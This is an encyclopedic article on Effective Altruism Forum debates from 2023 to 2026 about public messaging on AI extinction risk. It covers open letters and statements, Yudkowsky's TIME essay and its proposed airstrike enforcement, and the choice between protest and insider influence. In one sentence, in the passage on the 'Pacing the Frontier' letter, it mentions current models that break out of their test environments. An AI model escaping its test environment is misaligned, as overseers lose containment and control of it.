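# Effective Altruism Forum debates over public outreach and messaging on AI risk

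## The Forum and the open statements on AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Some give to global health charities, some campaign against factory farming, and many now work on the dangers of advanced AI. Their main public discussion site is the Effective Altruism Forum, usually called "the Forum". Readers can give each comment a karma vote for its quality and a separate agreement vote for whether they think it is right, so a comment can earn high karma from people who reject its conclusion.

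Much of the Forum's writing on AI concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. For years the people who worried about this talked mostly to each other, to AI researchers and to officials. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most capable systems for six months. Forum writers call such a halt a pause, and the protest group PauseAI demands one that lasts until developers show their systems to be safe. Since the letter, Forum writers have argued about whether and how people with these fears should address the public. They often refer to the Overton window, the range of positions a person can voice in public without others dismissing them out of hand.

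### The pause letter

Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the letter's text on the Forum on March 29, in *FLI open letter*. A user called jackva soon asked why people working on AI governance had no better letter ready, since they had probably known for some time that a moment would come when people would listen to bold demands.

Another user, MaxRa, guessed that broad public advocacy had been a low priority partly because people were unsure what to ask for and felt that the more concrete ideas still needed a lot of nuance. They could also talk directly to policymakers and to leaders in machine learning. The field was also tiny, and some key topics in AI governance depended on one or two extremely busy people. MaxRa was a self-described newcomer, but nobody in the thread disputed the guess. If the guess is right, the caution had a drawback, because people who wait until they know exactly what to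 ask for will be reacting to somebody else's letter when the public finally pays attention.

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also proposed longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The concerns it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control over civilization. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), over 1,800 chief executives and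 over 1,500 professors had signed by March 31.

Stein-Perlman's post earned 220 karma, and its comments were kinder than those on LessWrong, a related site, where the Forum user Tristan Williams called the comments brutal. Chris Leong granted that the timing might well be wrong, but argued that "the trigger has been pulled" and that it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice, and harder still to get anyone to notice the second time. He thought people should support this letter because it would open the Overton window. RedStateBlueState went further, writing "We should take the win" and arguing that the point was to raise awareness and that nobody expected an actual pause.

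That last reading is only partly right. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute said it mainly hoped for a real pause in which the companies would coordinate, and added that the proposal could help channel political will. RedStateBlueState's defense also has a drawback that no one in the thread mentioned. If signers ask for something they do not expect to get, officials have a reason to discount their next request.

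MaxRa saw real value in waiting, expecting AI's economic and cultural effects to become clearer over the coming years and political support for ambitious measures to grow as a result. It also seemed unwise to MaxRa to stake much reputation on a text that might not be well thought through, and people who didn't sign could still help by using the attention to publish better proposals. Others feared the letter would sound like crying wolf. Greg Colbourn, who had been drafting his own call for a global moratorium, opposed waiting. He thought a much better letter in two months would do less good than this one because the shock of GPT-4 was still fresh.

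Part of this disagreement was about how close the danger was. The user aqwalnut complained that the letter never explained what about GPT-4 made a halt urgent now. Colbourn answered that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to speed up work on GPT-5, and that a GPT-5 able to build GPT-6 by itself could set off a runaway process. Another user, titotal, replied that OpenAI had only mentioned help with functions like sales, support and programming, and put the chance of GPT-5 building its successor alone at about 0%. Will Aldred quoted a response from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had signed the letter. Bengio said that progress had sped up unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

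The defenders had less to say in support of the six-month length. Peter McCluskey supposed the number was a guess at how long the leading companies might comply. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing professor then working at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he was baffled until an academic friend explained why he had signed. The friend said that each new model made his papers on the previous one obsolete, and that six months would at least let researchers publish. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which was a reason not to ask for longer, but it conceded that the governance work it wanted would take more time than that.

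JWS supported the letter on balance but singled out its unverified signatures as a worry. The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and that people had maliciously added false names. It then tightened its checks on signatures and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

Elon Musk's signature was genuine, but it raised a different suspicion. According to a Forbes article that Aldred quoted, Musk had co-founded OpenAI, sought control of it and left in 2018 after the board refused, and the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder. On this account, the letter was a losing competitor's attempt to stop the leader. Aldred, who had signed the letter himself, thought this explained perhaps 20% of why it existed. In mid-April he added that Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, on March 9, before the letter came out. According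 to the institute, its own staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, and the other signatories learned of it only when they were asked to sign. This addresses who wrote the letter, but not the concern about Musk's funding. Whatever Musk's motives were, though, they cannot explain why Bengio and Russell signed.

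### The extinction statement

Two months later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signers Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. In a short preface to the *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS explained that it kept the statement brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list would make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

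Forum readers were delighted. One called it "brilliant coalition-building" and thought it had probably made the world much safer. Another, who had signed the pause letter and still thought it had helped, preferred parts of the new design because a list limited to relevant public figures is quicker to verify and a very simple claim keeps the discussion on topic.

Commenters were most puzzled by the CAIS statement's omission of climate change. One was surprised because they saw climate change as the one major risk the world was handling well, and found little reassurance in AI being ranked with neglected problems. Several others defended the omission. One argued that AI more closely resembles biological and nuclear threats because fewer actors are involved and the harm could come abruptly. Another expected the comparison to draw attacks from both sides in the United States, with the left taking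 it as indifference to climate change and the right as proof that AI risk was just as political. A third thought many potential signers would refuse to rank AI with climate change at all. These explanations were commenters' inferences, as CAIS did not explain the omission in the thread.

Readers also speculated about why Musk had not signed, suggesting that the organizers had failed to reach him or had never asked because he is controversial. One reader thought his name might have doubled the publicity. Another replied that his worries about AI were already public, so his signature would have added little and would have drawn reporters' attention away from the scientists.

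Outside the Forum the reaction was more suspicious. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most often objected that the labs wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Readers of the Financial Times made the same charge, and a Telegraph columnist explained that large firms can afford heavy compliance costs and new entrants cannot. On the Forum the standard reply was a graphic by Haydn Belfield showing that most of the signatories were academics, who own no AI company to protect. One Forum reader who had been using this reply argued that professors can have an interest too. In this reader's view, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms that professors contribute to and could fix, and toward a danger about which they can sign a statement and do nothing more.

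Belfield's point is good evidence about the signers' motives, but it does little to rebut the Telegraph's argument, because a rule can favor incumbents even if every signer is sincere. CAIS had a simpler defense, which was that it had proposed no rule.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight paragraphs | One sentence of 22 words |
| Demand | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, plus a list of policies | Priority for the risk, with no particular measure |
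| Signatories | Thousands of executives, professors and members of the public | Experts and public figures, including heads of the labs |
| Checking of names | Weak at first, tightened after false names appeared | Email confirmation or personal contact |

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter made a specific demand, so journalists and legislators could ask any lab whether it would stop. Critics could also attack the proposed length of the pause and its capability threshold. The CAIS statement made no demand, so Altman could sign it without changing anything his company did. When a Forum reader asked how the community should follow up, nobody in the thread named a next step. But the statement put lab heads on record, which made it much harder to dismiss fear of extinction as a concern only of outsiders and jealous rivals. It was received more warmly than the letter, though it is hard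 to tell how much of that was due to its design, because it came out after two months of press coverage that the letter had helped to start.

### Statements since 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that was short, like CAIS's, but demanded more than the institute had in 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute reported over 15,000 signatures on October 22. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) soon counted 32,214, with Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice.

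The lab heads did not sign this time. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies and none had accepted. He considered this a merit, because the new statement separated people who wanted to race to superintelligence "safely" from people who wanted no race at all, while both groups had been able to sign in 2023. He had deliberately left its terms loosely defined, because he thought experts could settle the legal wording once the political will existed.

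The statement drew little response on the Forum. A post linking to it, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), received 52 karma and one comment, in which Colbourn cited a poll where 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never developed or held back until proven safe. Forum users were active that day, when a post about a corporate donation to charity earned 321 karma. A user who reposted Tegmark's argument added that most of EA's money and influence was in the racing camp. Another user replied with a Forum poll of 39 voters, in which 39% wanted AI paused now or never built and another 21% wanted a pause if some trigger event occurred. The first user objected that none of the voters represented a large donor or a major EA organization.

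The next big letter came from employees of the leading AI labs, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the figure as 1,324 a few days later. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Colbourn had cited a similar prospect as his reason for haste in 2023, and titotal had dismissed it.

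Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting. The letter called for preparation but not for an immediate slowdown, used "pacing" instead of the loaded word "pause", and did not name the worst dangers, so that people with very different fears could sign. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it conceded too much to attract signatures. He objected in particular to the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that the public would take it to mean the current trouble with models that break out of their test environments, while signers could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was the right choice.

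Critics also repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Belfield's defense no longer applied because every signer worked for an AI company. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), one of the signers, answered that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. As in 2023, this addressed only half of the charge. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because they found it disturbing that the signers might mean what they said.

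CAIS has since gone well beyond its one-sentence statement. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long and ends with the judgment that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and a call to reject its pursuit of power. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had joined the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the effort and that over 1,000 people had signed.

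The organizers again confirmed names by email and chose wording that people could endorse for incompatible reasons. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Geoffrey Miller, who had defended the pause letter on the Forum in 2023, and Émile Torres, a persistent critic of effective altruism, also signed. The signers criticized Anthropic, the company run by Amodei, whose signature had helped make the 2023 statement news. One of their complaints was that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Commenters on Hacker News had said nearly the same about CAIS's first statement.

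## How blunt public warnings should be

A statement written for many signers has to leave out whatever some of them would refuse to sign. A person writing alone has more freedom but faces a harder choice between saying everything they believe, including any drastic remedy it implies, and saying only what the audience is ready to accept. Effective altruists tended strongly toward caution. In *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a Forum writer described a rough consensus in the movement that being blunt with the broader public about AI would cause "social havoc".

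Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had been warning about AI for about twenty years, took the opposite approach in TIME on March 29, 2023.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

Yudkowsky thought the pause letter asked for far too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. The same day jacquesthibs (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, quoted his demands at length on the Forum:

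- an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowered over the years as algorithms improve
- immediate international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold

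He might have spared systems built only for biology, but he was ready to drop that exception if it complicated matters.

Under the proposed enforcement, if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a breach of the ban more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Also under this proposal, diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

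Yudkowsky was asking states to use force under a rule they had announced in advance, not asking private people to attack anything. When critics accused him of calling for violence, he answered on Twitter that he had spelled out the force the treaty might require so that honest opponents could argue it was not worth it. He added that treating a call for law as a call for violence might encourage terrorism. A later LessWrong essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, draws the same distinction. It argues that people can avoid force from a few lawful authorities by learning their rules, but cannot avoid violence from just anyone that way. It also argues that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones.

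Some Forum readers found this too simple. Wil Perkins predicted that such messages would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or people working in AI. Daniel_Eth called that overconfident. He conceded that the message presumably raised the danger to AI workers somewhat, but did not think people's freedom to discuss it should depend on that fear.

David Mathers objected to the use of state force itself, because Yudkowsky's rule would cover countries that had never signed the treaty, and Mathers did not see how bombing them could count as enforcing it. Daniel_Eth compared the case with a country that stays outside the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly builds such weapons. He expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought smaller states might give in. A commenter on Yudkowsky's Forum copy of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All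 Down*, knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked anyone. JWS pointed to Israel's strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. Another user replied that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

Devin Kalish, who was mostly comfortable with Yudkowsky's proposal, thought critics were missing its weakest point, which was that Yudkowsky never specified how many countries, or which ones, would have to sign before a threat against the rest counted as law enforcement, so readers can assume whichever coalition they trust.

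### Honesty as a reason for bluntness

Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He said he wrote so starkly because he thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was and what it would take to fix it.

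On the Forum, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the proposal was not unusual for anyone who believes AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he considered Yudkowsky unusually frank about what treating the two alike means in practice. RobertM objected to worrying about appearances at all, because it encouraged people to manage how others see them when they should be "communicating our true beliefs about the world".

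Even the defenders softened the language. Bensinger summed up the proposal as "international treaties with teeth", and Mathers replied that the phrase obscured that the "teeth" were acts of war.

Mathers also questioned whether integrity is always a virtue here. He argued that people should be wary of extreme action, however sincere their beliefs, if they know that most experts think a catastrophe much less likely than they do. But he granted that Yudkowsky was only making a recommendation, and that governments would also hear from experts with more typical views. This seems the right way to limit the worry, because a blunt outlier does much less harm as one of many advisers than as the only one.

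In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, argued that frankness is a duty rather than a preference. They had met many people who privately thought all progress toward AGI should stop but publicly argued for something milder because they considered a stop infeasible. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They proposed a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters.

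Leahy and Gabe's practical argument was that silence creates a coordination problem, because each person who keeps quiet makes those who speak look like a fringe, which makes it harder for everybody else to speak. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. People in AI safety praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their wish for a stop. As a result, Leahy and Gabe wrote, people had repeatedly told them that most of the field disagreed with them.

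The post ended up at −5 karma. In the most upvoted comment, a reader objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the labs and the big funders believed in a stop at all. If they didn't, the norm would lead to people being accused of secret dishonesty when they simply disagreed.

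A more sympathetic commenter gave the best example for the post's side. On May 16, 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman about his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When pressed again, he said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. The minimum-wage comparison is a weak defense of his answers, because he was under oath and responding to a legislator's question about what he feared, not choosing which policy to promote.

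Lab leaders have since become more forthcoming. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, and that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Leahy and Gabe had hoped that candor from lab leaders would make coordination easier. The warnings have also drawn suspicion from commentators who took them for a scheme to raise share prices or shut out competitors, a charge Alexander (2026) rebuts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

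Gabe (Gabriel Alfour) later designed a campaign of direct briefings for the advocacy group ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most lawmakers have never heard the case about extinction, let alone rejected it, so experts who worry about respectability are working on the wrong problem. Some support comes from a tech founder who disagrees with him about public messaging. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), the founder credits a ControlAI team of three with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Bluntness did not stop the team from winning that support, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because no one briefed a comparable group of members more gently.

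### Credibility, allies and four friends

jacquesthibs, who had posted the TIME excerpts, was deeply concerned about them. He expected the appeal to fail. Its failure would then cost the field credibility and make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. He was less sure of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the main AI companies. Brian Tomasik added the danger of crying wolf: if a few years pass without disaster, people may ignore the next alarm.

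TeddyW, an AI developer and just the sort of person jacquesthibs worried about losing, replied furiously to the suggestion that developers expected to kill everyone and carried on because somebody else would do it anyway. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be", TeddyW wrote. Bensinger insisted that many people in machine learning did hold such beliefs. Linch, another user, had never met anyone working on AGI who put the chance of doom above 50%, but often talked to people at OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%, and thought that was nearly as damning. Linch's claim is more precise and would have been much harder for TeddyW to dismiss.

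Angering AI developers matters more under some plans than others. Tomasik distinguished two: staying friendly with AI companies while speeding up safety research, and getting governments to slow the companies down. Angry developers can ruin the first plan, but if governments act, developers have to comply. ThomasW doubted that one man's essay could discredit everyone warning about AI, now that people as different as Geoffrey Hinton and Yuval Noah Harari were also speaking about the risks.

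jacquesthibs predicted that the essay would alienate people. A day later, after a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing and Jeff Bezos followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, jacquesthibs began to see a path to much more investment in alignment.

Instead of speculating, a user called lilly tested the essay on four friends she considered very smart and reasonable. None of them was involved in EA, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and she had discussed AI risk with only one of them before. She checked her summary with all four.

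| | Reaction to the argument | What they wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | Struggled to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' belief seriously | Slow development drastically until safety measures are in place |
| Friend 2 | Found powerful, poorly understood, fast-moving AI an intuitive danger, but the essay overwrought and missing steps | Implement safeguards |
| Friend 3 | Found it hard to argue with, and compared disagreeing to anti-vaxxers arguing with virologists | Slow down |
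| Friend 4 | Thought the tone a little over the top and still expected AI to improve the world, perhaps from optimism bias | Add safeguards, since almost none exist |

None of lilly's four friends was repelled by the TIME essay, and her comment reporting their reactions received 124 karma. But they were thoughtful people who read it carefully as a favor to her, and she said they did not represent TIME's readers. Friends 1 and 3 largely deferred to Yudkowsky or to experts in general, so their agreement could easily change if the next expert they read says the opposite. There was also no milder article for lilly to compare with the essay. None of the four summaries mentions airstrikes or nuclear war, the part of the essay that Forum readers were arguing about.

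Researchers have since run larger tests, though these looked at which harms from AI concern people rather than how bluntly to describe them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of the results, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, likewise told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. These results suggest that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to protest. They provide little evidence about how blunt a warning about extinction should be, because the trial didn't vary the bluntness, and a gentle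 warning might do even worse.

### Whether the proposal needs near-certain doom

In the TIME thread, titotal called Yudkowsky's proposals entirely appropriate for someone who puts p(doom), the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, at about 100%, but called that number absurd. Another user, justsaying, thought the plan made sense above 99% and was insane below 20%. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* said nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged at about 1% and everyone would embrace them at 50%.

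RobertM replied that a response of roughly this severity could be right even if the risk were 10–20%, and told titotal to "run the math". He argued that countries already accept small increases in the risk of nuclear war for other goals, possibly including aid to Ukraine. Bensinger thought even a 15% chance of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. According to Alexander, over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

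In a separate post, titotal gave four arguments against threatening to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries:

1. The threat would fail. If China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes, titotal put the chance of compliance below 1%, because giving in would invite further ultimatums. The target would probably hide its data centers and speed up its research.
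2. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. It could spend trillions on alignment research, or cut off a defiant country's trade, chips and internet access. Such efforts would also lower p(doom), and with it the case for the threat.
3. It would be wrong. Outsiders could end up bombing Uganda over a medical AI meant to cure a local disease, to enforce a treaty Uganda had never signed.
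4. A hostile AI could exploit the policy by faking evidence of a secret cluster and letting the nuclear powers do the rest.

One reader answered that titotal was making too much of a passage about treaty enforcement, since treaties are backed by force anyway. Another replied that most treaties rely on sanctions or the threat that other parties will stop complying too. Kalish had a better answer to the first argument. NATO members promise to defend each other even though fighting a nuclear war over one small country would be worse than losing it. They do so because a credible promise makes an attack unlikely, so a threat can be worth making even if nobody would want to carry it out. But NATO's promise deters an attack, whereas this threat would have to make a great power give up something it already has, which is usually harder.

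The arithmetic RobertM asked for shows why people with the same p(doom) could still disagree. The numbers are illustrative, with a nuclear war counted as half as bad as extinction.

| AI risk without the threat | AI risk with it | Added risk of nuclear war | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 2 points | 5 − 1 = +4 |
| 15% | 14.5% | 4 points | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 4 points | 3.3 − 2 = +1.3 |
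| 99% | 99% | 4 points | 0 − 2 = −2 |

If p(doom) is 15%, the threat is worth making if it cuts that risk by a third, but not if it cuts it by a thirtieth and further raises the risk of war. Any proportional cut is more valuable when p(doom) is higher, so a cut of a thirtieth is worth having at 99%. But if titotal's first argument is right and the threat achieves nothing, it isn't worth making at any p(doom). It is therefore wrong to claim either that the plan makes sense only near 100% or that it obviously makes sense there. When justsaying asked Bensinger to estimate the two quantities that matter, the cut in AI risk and the chance of a large nuclear war after an American strike on China, nobody in the thread gave an estimate of either.

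### The book and the complaint about caveats

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title was its message. Several reviewers close to the field were unhappy with it. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it significantly less coherent than the authors' earlier work, and Transformer's *Book Review* called it a needed wake-up call but a chore to read. One Forum reviewer wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had been excited to see the founder of the field explain why experts were so worried, but came away disappointed.

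The most useful criticism came from a former colleague of the authors. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he recommended the book to lay readers as the best introduction available, but objected that it conflated two claims. The more careful claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The title makes the broader claim, without the condition about techniques. To accept it, a reader has to believe that nothing learned in the meantime will help, even if superintelligence is decades away and researchers have years of practice with weaker but still powerful systems. He thought the authors believed this but had barely argued for it.

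A similar dispute arose under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. A defender of the book argued that few people could be over 90% sure that racing to superintelligence would go well, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill's side answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance, and that although many more people can accept that claim, it cannot be used to defend the title.

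In 2026 a Forum commenter made the opposite complaint, under a post about why the field was losing the public argument. The commenter had received nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words, one of which strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The commenter wrote that the book's title was the kind of line that could break through, but that the community "killed all the momentum" by pointing out that things were not so simple. The commenter wanted all campaigners to start by saying that AI will probably kill us all and that stopping it is the most urgent task there is, and to leave the qualifications until the public was alarmed. The commenter cited advertisers and Donald Trump as models, while also calling Trump a shameless liar.

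The complaint about length is fair, since hardly anyone outside the field will read nine such emails. There is little evidence for lost momentum. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that the book had reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart, and second in Britain. Nobody has shown that sales or interest then fell because of hedging on a forum few book buyers read. The post's own author instead thought the problem was that popular AI-risk videos drew millions of viewers and then steered them to newsletters, when they could have asked them to do something political.

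The two-stage plan also conflicts with the main argument for bluntness in 2023. Bensinger, RobertM and Leahy all wanted people to say what they believed. The former colleague who criticized the book was doing so, because he thinks its thesis is wrong. If he had publicly supported the book instead, he would have broken the norm that Leahy and Gabe proposed. And if campaigners predict near-certain death now and mention a 15% estimate later, their opponents will be able to quote their earlier statements against them.

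A calibrated claim can also be short. The same critic said he would gladly back a message that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that companies should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so. That message fits in a thirty-second video, and a person with a p(doom) of 15% can say it without lying.

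## Protest and public campaigning versus influence from inside

Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, wanted people who were warning about AI to protest in the streets. She had organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, and she took up AI only after the pause letter came out. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that people in AI safety had always explained their lack of interest in popular support by saying the public did not understand the issue. Then polls in 2023 showed wide support for slowing AI down.

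Elmore borrowed the terms "inside game" and "outside game" from animal welfare campaigners. The inside game is working within the institutions one wants to change, for instance by taking a job at an AI company or advising officials. The outside game is pressuring them through protests, petitions and mass organizing. She thought people working on AI safety had played only the inside game because their fears had been outside the Overton window for so long that nothing else could have worked.

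She made her case in September 2023, during a Forum debate about pausing AI. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* shows 263 points for her post, the highest total in the collection. Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would itself backfire has 141. Elmore's case rests on five premises:

1. The public is ready to support strong action on AI.
2. Public advocacy has changed laws and customs before.
3. Pressure from outside helps the people working inside.
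4. "Pause AI" is a short demand that is hard to misunderstand.
5. Companies should have to prove that AI is safe, instead of critics having to prove that it is dangerous.

### Polls on a pause

Elmore relied on American polls. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a British poll soon afterward, and Greg Colbourn cited the 2025 poll under the superintelligence statement.

| When | Pollster | Question | Result |
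|---|---|---|---|
| Week after the March 2023 letter | YouGov, US | Pause on AI research, in several framings | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities, US | The same, worded more neutrally | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities, US | Regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs | 70% yes, 21% no |
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, US | Go slowly and deliberately with AI | 82% agree |
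| August 21–27, 2023 | US poll cited by Elmore | Six-month pause | 58% support |
| Autumn 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI, UK | Global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% support |
| October 2025 | Poll cited by Colbourn | Superhuman AI never, or not until proven safe | 64% agree |

One commenter doubted that such answers meant much, since almost half of American adults also tell pollsters they support a ban on factory farming. Another, who had helped rerun the factory farming poll, replied that support for the ban had dropped to about 15%. Support for a pause fell by at most ten points under Rethink Priorities' wording and remained a bare majority. But none of these polls measured whether AI would decide anyone's vote, and the first commenter thought that was the kind of support politicians respond to.

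Another reader objected that the United States is one of the countries most pessimistic about AI, according to Ipsos polling. Elmore answered that she was writing about American advocacy and expected the country to lead on policy. She also pointed out that Ipsos had asked whether AI products do more good than harm, and said she would answer yes herself about the products available at the time. The British result suggests that Americans were not alone in wanting limits, though it does not measure opinion in China. The 2025 poll asked about superhuman AI, so it cannot show whether support for a general pause has risen or fallen since 2023.

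### Past campaigns and the radical flank

Elmore's historical examples were the abolition of slavery, votes for American women, and the temperance movement that brought about Prohibition. She conceded that causation is hard to prove in such cases and that some of the changes were not desirable. Her examples also leave out campaigns that failed.

Forum user Rudolf cited environmentalism, which had good science and huge popular support but also fought nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He thought protest worked best against plain political oppression, while progress on complicated technical questions usually came from experts such as the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation. Joseph Miller, a PauseAI organizer in Britain, answered that the public only needed to see that building something smarter than yourself is dangerous, and could do so without understanding the technical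 problem.

Another PauseAI supporter had listed the limited research on protests among his reasons for doubt. He later reviewed the best studies he could find and became more confident that peaceful protests work. His review supports the general case for protest, but it does less to address Rudolf's worry that a movement could win and still pick the wrong target.

Elmore used the Humane League to show how outsiders help insiders. The group negotiates welfare promises with meat companies but also holds protests, while more radical groups break into farms at night and film what they find. Companies sign the promises partly because refusing could bring something worse. She expected AI companies to behave the same way, and thought they might beg outside evaluators to test their models if public pressure was strong enough.

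Social movement writers call this a radical flank effect, meaning how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. It can also harm the moderate groups. A campaigner against fur farming told Elmore that people often began by objecting to "our" tactics of putting paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages, although his organization had never done either. Others feared that protests would alienate company executives who had been willing to sign the extinction statement, but Elmore thought this worry was overblown.

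One reader found the emphasis on public campaigning odd because, if the public already agreed, campaigners could go straight to policymakers or lobby the industry to oppose new laws less strongly. Elmore's side replied that industry opposition would continue after any victory, so campaigners would need to maintain public support.

### A short demand and the burden of proof

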